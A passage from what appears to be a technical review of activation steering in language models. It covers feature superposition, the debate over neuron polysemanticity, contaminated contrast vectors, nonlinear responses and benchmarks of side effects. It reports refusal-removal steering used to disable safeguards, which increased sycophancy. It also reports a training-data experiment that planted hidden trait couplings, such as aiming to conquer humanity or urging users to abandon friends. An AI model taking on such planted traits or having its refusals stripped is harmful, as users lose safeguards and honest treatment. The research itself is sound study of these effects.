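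Steering also weakens the protection that sparsity gives against interference. A feature that is normally active on one token in a thousand becomes active on every steered token, often at an unusually high value, and has to share space with any other features active there. Elhage and colleagues point out that when too many features are active at once, their interference adds up until several different combinations of features could explain the same activation. Later layers may then respond to the wrong combination.

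Chance overlap explains some side effects better than others. A push of length 8 shifts thousands of unrelated readings, each by a small amount and in no particular direction, so the model should become generally less accurate or less coherent as α rises. Chance overlap is a poor explanation for a large change in one specific behaviour when the text stays fluent, because that change would require a cosine much larger than 1/64.

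### Overlap that carries meaning

The directions for related concepts often have large cosines between them. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reviews work that distinguishes incidental overlap, between unrelated concepts, from structural overlap, which reflects relationships in the training data. It also argues that interference depends on more than angles, since two overlapping concepts interfere more if they often occur together or take large values.

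Overlap between feature directions can help a model. Suppose texts that mention snow usually also mention cold. If the directions for snow and cold partly coincide, the presence of snow raises the reading for cold, which is usually correct. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained small networks on correlated features and found that the networks arrange these features so that interference reinforces the signal. The arrangements include clusters of related meanings like those in real language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large models use the angles between important features to encode how they are related, rather than keeping the features perpendicular.

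Useful overlap is harder to deal with in steering than accidental overlap. When a program pushes an activation towards cold, the reading for snow also rises, and later layers cannot distinguish this rise from one caused by snow in the text. An operator could make the steering vector perpendicular to snow, but it might then no longer represent cold as the model learned it. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) acknowledges that reducing the alignment between features reduces side effects, but hypothesizes that forcing features to be perpendicular may distort the concepts. The amount of any distortion probably depends on the pair of concepts.

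*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares the angles between emotion directions in a speech model with the results of steering. It splits ten speakers into two groups of five and computes each emotion's direction once per group, to find how high a cosine to expect for a single emotion. The two versions of "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" from one group and "surprise" from the other had a cosine of 0.60. For "happy", the cosine was 0.60 between its two versions and 0.59 with "surprise". "Sad" was much more distinct, with a cosine between its two versions 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion. These margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not, and they could be measured before the model generated any audio.

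The same experiment shows that cosine similarity can overstate how closely two concepts are related. When all ten speakers contributed to every direction, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices. Vectors for two text behaviours could look related for the same reason if a researcher computed both from the same prompts.

Overlap seems to cause errors in unsteered language models too. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that, after controlling for the large-scale structure of the representations, interference between features predicts when a model will fail to combine several concepts correctly. It attributes most of the damage to the single feature that makes the smallest angle with the others the model needs for that input. By the same logic, an operator who wants to protect a behaviour should worry more about the few directions closest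 to the steering vector than about the thousands that overlap with it by chance.

### Neurons, and where facts are stored

The overlap described so far is between directions in the residual stream. The stream's individual entries have no special role, because rotating the whole space and the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. In an MLP block, by contrast, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis.

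Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are called polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and so can't give each feature its own. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the two ideas are distinct. For example, in a network with two neurons, one feature might raise both neurons' activations by equal amounts, while a second raises one and lowers the other by equal amounts. Each neuron then responds to both features, but this isn't superposition, because the features have perpendicular directions and don't outnumber the neurons.

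The formula for a neuron needs one addition for current models, most of which use gated neurons. These have two lists of input weights, w_gate and w_in, and the block computes

MLP(x) = Σ_u SiLU(x · w_gate,u) (x · w_in,u) w_out,u

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that can output slightly negative values. The two products can each be positive or negative, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) found that the four combinations of signs can have quite different functions. The neuron adds w_out to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so recent studies often count each sign, or "pole", of a neuron separately.

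A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, whatever the input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" both when the text concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output has the same meaning in both cases, but someone who looked only at what activates it would find computer security and the Bible, and might well call it polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron activates, of the kind used in earlier research, does not mention John.

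A fact usually draws on many neurons of this kind. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and found that they generally had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, although the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. For example, if 50 neurons each add 0.2 along the direction for the right answer, removing one only lowers the total from 10 to 9.8. No single neuron contains the fact, and each may also contribute to other facts, as the "John" neuron does.

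A task can involve many neurons that are still only a small share of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after subjects such as "the secretaries near the cars". They kept the neurons that most influenced the choice and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons linked the city to its state, and changing those groups changed the answer.

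Steering changes the inputs to these neurons. If enough of the 50 neurons in the example respond less, or others respond more, the model can answer a question incorrectly even though its weights still contain the answer. This is one way steering can reduce accuracy on knowledge tests.

### The dispute over whether neurons are tangled

In the October 2026 paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. According to Cammarata, most neurons have one main function, and those that seem to have several usually have related ones.

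Cammarata, who had helped to find an early and much-cited example of superposition, retracts it as part of the case. The example was a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 that appeared to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. On a second look, nothing later in the network uses that combination, so it was not a way of storing cars. InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts to save space.

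The main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which classed roughly 90% of neuron poles as having one main function and about 7% as having two related functions, and left 2% to 4% unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to neurons that extend to neighbouring concepts during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

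The 90% is a loose estimate, as Cammarata says. It depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

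The company's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the other parts of the network that drive it and use its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages where it fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are nevertheless polysemantic.

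Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not confirm the 90% figure, because it measures something else. The "John" neuron, for example, passes a test of what it adds, but its result on a test of what activates it would depend on how the auditor described its two contexts.

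Their result also depends on the Jacobian lens (J-lens), the tool they used to read the output vectors. It estimates which concepts a vector at an intermediate layer represents by averaging, over many tokens, how small changes at that layer affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy measurements that corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version. Such noise could hide a second concept or suggest one that isn't there, so it could have made the 1% figure too high or too low.

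*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, examined whether the sparsity Goodfire found in one model holds across others. The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose steeply.

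| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also makes Goodfire's own figure less striking. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that the router chose, but they left another expert, which processes every token, intact. Including that expert, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

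In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

The claim that most neurons have one job could still be true, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have a clear function. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly, but until someone outside Goodfire does that, the figure rests on the company's own audits. The reply does show that a small percentage of a model's neurons can be a very large number, so a neuron-by-neuron explanation of what a large model does with one token could be very long even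 if every neuron is easy to understand.

### What the dispute means for steering

Most steering acts on the residual stream, where the case for superposition is stronger than it is in neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model near its capacity, but not in its neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs it more. Another is that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into components, in which the MLP blocks used fewer components than they had neurons.

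The neuron count and residual stream width of Llama 3.1 8B support the first reason. About 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons per entry. If most of them have distinct functions, their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Directions would therefore overlap even if the neurons were clean, and more distinct functions would mean more overlap. The figure of 112 is an upper limit on the crowding, not an estimate, because many neurons may share a function and not everything they write has to remain readable through all the later layers.

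The two views still lead to different expectations about side effects. If networks pack unrelated concepts together because they rarely occur together, a side effect can turn up anywhere, and the meaning of the target behaviour gives little help in predicting it. An operator would need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features before steering. If Cammarata is right, side effects that pass through neurons should mostly affect related things. Strengthening the Titanic neuron might bring in steamships but should not bring in tax law. Neurons would also be usable for steering without further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector when its context occurs. A later section covers how well steering with neurons works.

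But a neuron with one job can still serve unrelated purposes, because the same function is useful in many places. An operator who strengthened the "John" neuron to improve answers about password tools would also affect answers about the Gospels. Behaviours such as caution or conciseness probably involve many reusable functions, so neurons with one job each would make the side effects of steering these behaviours easier to trace, but not necessarily smaller. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that steering can damage behaviour that should stay the same even after researchers have correctly located the concept.

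Side effects might also depend on the number of neurons in use. If a vector appreciably changed one in a thousand of the neurons used to process a token, it would change about 14 neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286 in the largest. But each neuron may contribute less in a larger model, so these counts alone do not show that side effects grow with model size. Almost all steering experiments that measured side effects used models at the smaller end of this range.

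Overlap between the directions for related concepts could explain some known side effects. For example, a model steered towards minimal answers also gives fewer examples, and those two directions plausibly overlap. The political shifts that Siu and colleagues saw when they steered models to invent fewer facts are harder to explain this way. Accuracy has no obvious connection with agreement with the political left or right, and chance overlap of about 1/64 seems too small to cause changes of up to 28%. The training data may link accuracy to political agreement in a way nobody has identified, or the vector may have contained other concepts besides the one it was named for.

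## Other causes of side effects: mixed vectors and nonlinear processing

Steering can have side effects even in a model without superposition, where each concept has its own perpendicular direction. A steering vector can carry several concepts, because the two sets of texts used to compute it usually differ in more than the target behaviour. Even a vector that carries only one concept can have side effects, because later layers do not respond in proportion to the size of the change.

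### Contrast pairs that differ in more than the target

In the previous section's notation, an activation is a sum of feature directions f_i, each multiplied by the feature's current value a_i. Averaging over each set of texts and subtracting gives

v = Σ_i (ā_i⁺ − ā_i⁻) f_i

where ā_i⁺ and ā_i⁻ are the average values of feature i in texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not. Any feature whose average differs between the two sets enters the vector. If the short answers in a dataset are also more formal than the long ones, a vector for conciseness contains formality, and collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help.

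*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as unintended features that typically get mixed into a steering vector. Some can remain even after a researcher has tried to balance the data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where contrast pairs that set a young woman against an old man produced an age vector that also changed the person's gender. Using the word "person" on both sides of each pair and taking activations only from the words for age gave a cleaner edit.

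The unwanted part of a vector can also be the answer itself. Suppose a researcher wants a vector that improves reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another, and subtracts the model's activations on questions it got wrong from its activations on questions it got right. If most of the errors come from questions whose answer is "contradiction", the resulting vector mainly separates one answer from the other. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues that this happens whenever a model's failures are concentrated in one of two classes. Vectors computed by PCA failed in the same way as difference-of-means vectors.

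Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured how much of a vector's effect came from extras of this kind. They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards taking risks in two games, one of which involves choosing how many cards to flip. Some of the vectors came from task instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", and others came from the models' own choices in the games. They then computed twelve directions for surface properties, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and subtracted them from the vectors. The task-instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the models' choices (95% interval 18% to 47%), mostly because they lost their push towards large quantities. The vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%. Players take risks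 in the card game by flipping many cards, so the subtraction probably removed some of the intended push towards risk-taking along with the extras.

### The competing-target test

Researchers usually check a steering vector against an unsteered model and against random vectors. A vector can pass both checks even if it mixes the target with something closely related. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose comparing the steering vector with one built the same way for a rival target.

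The two rival frameworks are Kantian deontology, in which the rightness of an act depends on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on the resulting welfare. The researchers recorded activations on 64 moral dilemmas at layer 20 of three 32-layer models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B). They told the models either just to give a decision and its reasons, or to do so under one of the two frameworks, which the instruction defined. From the differences in activations, they computed Kantian and utilitarian vectors using three methods: averaging, PCA and a linear probe.

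They then steered the models on new dilemmas. A judge model scored every answer for both frameworks, whichever vector had produced it. It gave up to two points each for the moral standard used, its application to the situation and the support it gave the conclusion, and divided the total by six. If K(v) and U(v) are the average Kantian and utilitarian scores under vector v, then

specificity = ½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U)] + ½ [U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

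Suppose the Kantian vector raised the Kantian score by 0.20 and the utilitarian score by 0.18, while the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.19. Both vectors would look successful compared with an unsteered model. But the specificity is only 0.01, so an operator would get nearly the same result from either vector.

A small experiment can fail to find a difference that exists. Xu and Sun therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. They set the margin at 1/12, or half a point on the six-point rubric. Two vectors count as equivalent if the one-sided 95% upper bound on their specificity is below 1/12 and a second statistical test gives the same result.

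All 18 combinations of model, recipe and positive strength in the main experiment met this standard, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. When the prompt named the framework instead, the two scores differed by 0.74 to 0.98. In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. The unsteered OLMo model scored 0.83 for both frameworks. With a Kantian instruction, it scored 1.00 and 0.00. With either vector, both scores stayed at 0.83 and the wording barely changed.

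That example points to a weakness in the main experiment. Its highest steering strength was between a sixth and a half of the natural strength (the average distance between activations under the two instructions), and no vector passed the researchers' test of usefulness on the new dilemmas. Two vectors with almost no effect will produce similar answers. The vectors did have some effect on Llama and OLMo. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors sometimes produced word-for-word the same answer on these models, and that answer nearly always differed from the unsteered one. On Qwen, most of the identical answers were the same as the unsteered ones.

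A follow-up at twice the natural strength is more informative. Xu and Sun also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and these show that the test can detect a real difference. The table gives the separation between rivals on the same measure.

| Model | Frameworks, prompted | Frameworks, steered | Tones, prompted | Tones, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
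| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors exceeded the 0.083 margin in every model, and each moved answers towards its own tone. The framework vectors exceeded it only in OLMo. Both lowered the utilitarian score there, with the Kantian vector lowering it more, and text quality fell below the researchers' limits.

The difference comes from how much the vectors overlap. Any two vectors v_K and v_U split exactly into a shared part, s = (v_K + v_U)/2, and a specific part, d = (v_K − v_U)/2, so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine of c, the specific part makes up (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length. The framework vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, so the part that distinguishes Kant from utilitarianism makes up 5% to 8%. For the tone vectors, with cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, the specific part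 makes up 25% to 40%.

Most of a framework vector seems to represent a request to apply some framework. The part that framework vectors share aligns much better with the effect of an instruction to use an unnamed ethical framework than with the effect of adding an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. It also has a cosine of about 0.7 with the part that an economic and a legal perspective share, so it is not specific to ethics. Adding the shared part alone moved answers towards Kantian reasoning in all three models, but the shift was clearly larger than a random vector's only in OLMo. Adding a utilitarian vector could therefore make an answer less utilitarian.

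Steering with the specific part alone helped somewhat. At up to four times its natural strength, it recovered 25% to 40% of the separation that prompts achieved, before quality fell too far. Unlike the cosines, these scores depend on a judge model, and they are rough. A second judge's scores correlated only weakly with the first's on Kantian reasoning (0.22 to 0.34), but they led to the same verdict on every configuration it scored in the main experiment.

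### How later layers can respond out of proportion

Even a vector that represents only one concept passes through later layers, where neurons respond nonlinearly. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input is −1.5 on some token outputs zero. If either of two steering vectors alone raises the input by 1, to −0.5, the output is still zero. Adding both vectors raises the input to 0.5 and activates the neuron, which can start a behaviour that neither vector causes by itself.

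A single vector can produce different behaviours at different strengths for a similar reason. Suppose one neuron switches on at α = 1 and promotes a behaviour, while another switches on at α = 2 and suppresses it twice as strongly. Their combined output is g(α − 1) − 2g(α − 2), where g is the ReLU. It is 0 at α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2 and returns to 0 at α = 3. Someone who tested only α = 1 and α = 3 would miss the behaviour.

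If y is a score for some behaviour and depends smoothly on the activation h, then for small α

y(h + αv) ≈ y(h) + α (g · v) + ½ α² (vᵀHv)

Here g is the gradient, or how fast y changes with each entry of h, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. The cosine arguments of the previous section apply only to the middle term. If v is perpendicular to g, the middle term is zero, but the last term may not be. Later sections cover a method that uses curvature to protect chosen abilities, and changes in the length of the activation, which are another source of nonlinearity.

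Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports two experiments in which the model's response to steering was far from linear. In the first, Hewitt found a single direction v and four strengths α₁ to α₄ such that adding α₁v steers for only the first of four tasks, adding α₂v steers for only the second, and so on. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for a different task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

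The experiments contradict two common readings of the linear representation hypothesis, which Hewitt takes from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. One is that a feature's intensity corresponds to how far the activation extends along its direction, so moving the activation further should produce more of the same behaviour. The other is that adding the vectors for two features represents both together. Hewitt accepts that models have a surprising amount of linear structure and may use some directions linearly, but argues against relying on this. Because a model might respond to any intervention in a complicated way, Hewitt argues that safety researchers should trust thorough evaluations over geometric intuition.

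### What trained vectors reveal about ordinary ones

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, so it is unclear whether difference-of-means vectors ever behave this way. Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, and replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is odd too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving more of the text's quality. Hewitt invites anyone who considers the distinction crucial to define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

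But the objection holds even without a definition of naturalness. A steering vector has thousands of adjustable entries, and the first experiment had to satisfy only four conditions. Its success proves that such directions exist but doesn't show how common they are. Researchers who compute a vector as a difference of means don't adjust it based on its effect on the output, so the vector would have this property only by accident.

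Existing measurements of ordinary steering are mixed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that behaviour followed a smooth S-shaped curve as steering strength changed. The curve was roughly linear between strengths of −1 and 1 and levelled off beyond that, as expected if steering changes the log-odds of a behaviour in proportion to α. Hewitt's first vector does not produce such an orderly response. However, a curve for one behaviour does not show whether another appears at higher strengths. Ordinary vectors also contained the sharp directions that caused erratic reactions in Azizi and colleagues' experiments.

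A direct test would use a few hundred difference-of-means vectors, score many behaviours at closely spaced strengths, and count how often a behaviour appears at one strength and vanishes at a higher one. It would also test pairs of vectors added together. Until someone runs this test, Hewitt's warning applies most directly to trained vectors, which include some of the most effective ones. For difference-of-means vectors, the practical lesson is only that operators should test for side effects at the strength and in the combination they intend to use.

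### A behaviour that survived the removal of its direction

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) used ordinary difference-of-means vectors, but on a model they had taught to associate two behaviours. They generated 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and fiction, about an invented character with two unrelated traits, such as Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees. They mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-9B to predict the next token. Afterwards, the model still showed neither trait when asked about its favourite animal or tree.

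A vector for loving owls was the average activation over up to 500 responses that showed the preference, minus the average over up to 500 that showed a contrasting preference or a refusal. It was tested at each of the model's 32 layers separately, at a range of strengths. At the best settings, the model always chose owls. The same vector also made it name the acacia as its favourite tree in up to 60% of its answers, although nothing in the steering data concerned trees.

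If the directions for owls and acacias overlap, removing the overlap should remove the side effect. Hahm and colleagues therefore built an acacia vector v_B in the same way and subtracted its component from the owl vector v_A at each layer:

v' = v_A − [(v_A · v_B) / |v_B|²] v_B

The new vector is exactly perpendicular to v_B. It still produced the owl preference in every answer at its best settings, and the acacia preference still appeared. The results for the other two characters were similar.

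| Character | Steered towards | Other behaviour | Rate with v_A | Rate with v' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacias | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics and computing | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Urging users to give up human friends | 70% | 60% |

Each rate is the highest across all the layers and strengths tested. Each setting had only ten answers, so a difference of ten percentage points is one answer. The table can't show whether projection made the side effects slightly weaker or stronger, but it does show that they were still common at some settings. Picking the highest rate from many settings exaggerates the side effects, but it cannot have created them, because the second behaviour never appeared when the researchers ran the same search on the original model, which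 had never seen the documents.

Hahm and colleagues conclude that overlap between the extracted directions cannot fully explain the results. That fits nonlinear processing: later layers may have learned to turn signs of the character into all of its traits. But a mixed vector could produce the same result. Suppose the owl vector is p + o and the acacia vector is p + a, where p represents the character, o and a represent the two preferences, and all three are perpendicular and of length one. Projection then leaves

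v' = (p + o) − ½(p + a) = ½p + o − ½a

Half of the character component remains, and later layers could restore the acacia preference from it. The projection also removes only one estimate of the acacia direction. Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour can be nearly perpendicular, so another acacia direction may remain.

The association did not depend on steering. System prompts that mentioned only the first trait brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers. Fine-tuning on the first trait brought out the second in 23% to 93% of answers, across this model and gpt-oss-20B. After fine-tuning on a similar but different trait, such as a preference for eagles, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. Associations could also form a chain. After further documents linked acacias to the Korean city of Gumi, a model fine-tuned to prefer owls always named Gumi as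 its favourite city, though no document mentioned owls and Gumi together. Associations could also run in only one direction. For example, fine-tuning on Ducky's hostility to friendship did not bring out the rubber-duck style. The next section covers such asymmetries in ordinary steering.

These associations were unusually explicit, since the researchers wrote the documents to present the two traits as markers of each other. Links in ordinary training data are probably less explicit, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a realistic pretraining mixture. Still, the experiment suggests that training data describing a kind of writer who has both traits may be one possible cause of side effects between behaviours with no obvious connection, such as the political shifts that Siu and colleagues saw when they steered against hallucination.

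### Telling the causes apart

Some observations would favour one cause over another.

| Observation | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The side effect disappears when the researcher rebuilds the vector from pairs matched on the extra property | A mixed vector |
| A vector built in the same way for a rival target has the same side effect | A component that both vectors share |
| The side effect persists across vectors from well-matched but very different datasets, and disappears when the researcher subtracts the other behaviour's direction | Overlap between the model's own directions |
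| The side effect has the same sign at α and −α, or appears and then vanishes as α rises | Nonlinear processing |
| Two vectors together cause a behaviour that neither causes at any strength alone | Nonlinear processing |

Based on the first row, an easy experiment on the political shifts would be to rebuild the hallucination vector from questions on other topics and see whether the shifts change. For the fourth row, a researcher should compare log-odds rather than probabilities at different steering strengths, because probabilities level off near 0 and 1 even when the model's response is linear in log-odds.

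Another approach compares two ways of removing a direction. Subtracting it from the steering vector tests whether the two overlap at the layer where steering begins. Removing it from the model's activations at every layer also stops later components from recreating it. Kocielnik and colleagues steered with vectors built from their models' own choices and used both methods to remove the directions of the task-instruction vectors. Subtracting those directions from the steering vectors left 92% of the effect on the models' behaviour, but removing them at every layer left only 40%. The two sets of vectors were therefore nearly separate where steering began but depended on some of the same later computation.

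The second kind of removal can give misleading results because it may damage the model's ability to answer at all. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve surface directions from the activations while the models filled in questionnaires, steering stopped working, but the unsteered answers changed too. Steering still worked when they removed the same number of random directions, so the damage came from removing specific directions that the models needed, possibly just to produce a number.

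## Measuring and forecasting effects on other behaviours

Most steering papers test only a few behaviours besides the target, so they can miss side effects. Two studies measured side effects much more widely. Siu and colleagues steered models towards five safety goals and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours one at a time, scored the answers for 67 behaviours, and then tried to forecast the side effects without steering.

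### Side effects across safety tests

Siu and colleagues posted their benchmark, SteeringSafety, in 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its datasets cover nine areas, and the researchers steered models in five of them.

| Area | What the tests measure | Steered? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model answers harmful requests | Yes |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions | Yes |
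| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups | Yes |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that the supplied text contradicts or does not support | Yes |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Invented answers to questions about Wikipedia facts | Yes |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring brands, claiming human traits, prolonging conversations | No |
| Reasoning | Easy and expert-level questions, and questions about long documents | No |
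| Epistemic integrity | Belief in common misconceptions, and altering a user's opinion while rewording it | No |
| Normative judgement | Short moral dilemmas, and agreement with left- or right-leaning opinions | No |

They steered models to reduce bias and hallucination. They also steered them to remove refusals, to measure how easily someone could disable a model's safeguards. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On each, they compared five methods: difference of means with ablation, difference of means with affine editing, contrastive activation addition, PCA and linear artificial tomography.

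Let y_d be the unsteered model's score on dataset d, y'_d the steered model's score, and n the number of datasets outside the steered area. Then

entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ_d (y'_d − y_d)² ]

Suppose steering changes four untargeted scores by −10, +10, −2 and +2 points. The squared changes are 100, 100, 4 and 4, which average 52, so the entanglement is √52, or about 7.2 points. The formula also gives extra weight to changes concentrated in a few scores. If one score falls by 20 points and the other three stay the same, the entanglement is 10 points, compared with 5 points if all four scores fall by 5.

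Success on the target is measured on a different scale, as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, (y'_d − y_d)/(1 − y_d), averaged over the datasets in the steered area. Raising a score from 80% to 85% therefore counts as 25%, because it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. Average entanglement for these two exceeded 10 points on Llama and reached about 5 points on the other two models. The largest fall in a social behaviour was 76%. Entanglement for reasoning was below 2 points in every case.

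The test format may explain some of this contrast. The model chooses an answer in most of the reasoning questions and writes free text in the social tests, which gives steering more opportunities to change the result. But the model also chooses an answer in the tests of normative judgement, and those scores changed a great deal. Siu and colleagues' limit on changes in next-token probabilities probably also helped protect reasoning. Accuracy can collapse under other conditions, as it did in the Llama model steered to be "motivational".

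Removing refusals affected almost every area. Most consistently, it made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Scores on moral dilemmas fell by up to 26%, but the harmful effect on morality and explicit bias ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen. Removing refusals does not necessarily make a model more toxic or less moral.

Steering against intrinsic hallucination shifted Gemma politically to the left and Llama to the right. The sizes of these shifts are less certain than their directions, because Siu and colleagues report maximum shifts of 21% to the right and 19% to the left in the abstract on the conference's website, but 25% and 28% in the paper.

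Two vectors can have different side effects even when they have the same target and work about equally well. Vectors from contrastive activation addition and PCA both made Llama invent fewer facts, but the PCA vector also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while the contrastive activation addition vector increased it. To look up the side effects of reducing hallucination, an operator therefore needs to know which vector and model produced them.

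Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing success on the target by entanglement. On refusal, affine editing scored between 6.0 and 9.7 across the three models. On hallucination in Llama, the best method, PCA, scored 1.8. But a vector that has very little effect can also have a high ratio. A vector that achieves 50% of the possible improvement with 7 points of entanglement has the same ratio as one that achieves 5% with 0.7 points. Linear artificial tomography had ratios above 7 for bias on Gemma and Qwen, although no method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement there.

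Results also depend on how researchers choose the steering settings. When Siu and colleagues stopped discarding settings that disturbed ordinary text, steering often worked better on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tested two smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The ranking of the methods was stable across the three sizes, and refusal steering affected social behaviours most in all of them.

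### From scored answers to one cell of a matrix

SteeringSafety steers too few behaviours to show whether side effects follow a general pattern. Ong and colleagues built a matrix showing how steering each behaviour (rows) affects each behaviour they measured (columns). The behaviours include adding humour, asking clarifying questions, making the smallest possible fix to a program and detecting harmful intent.

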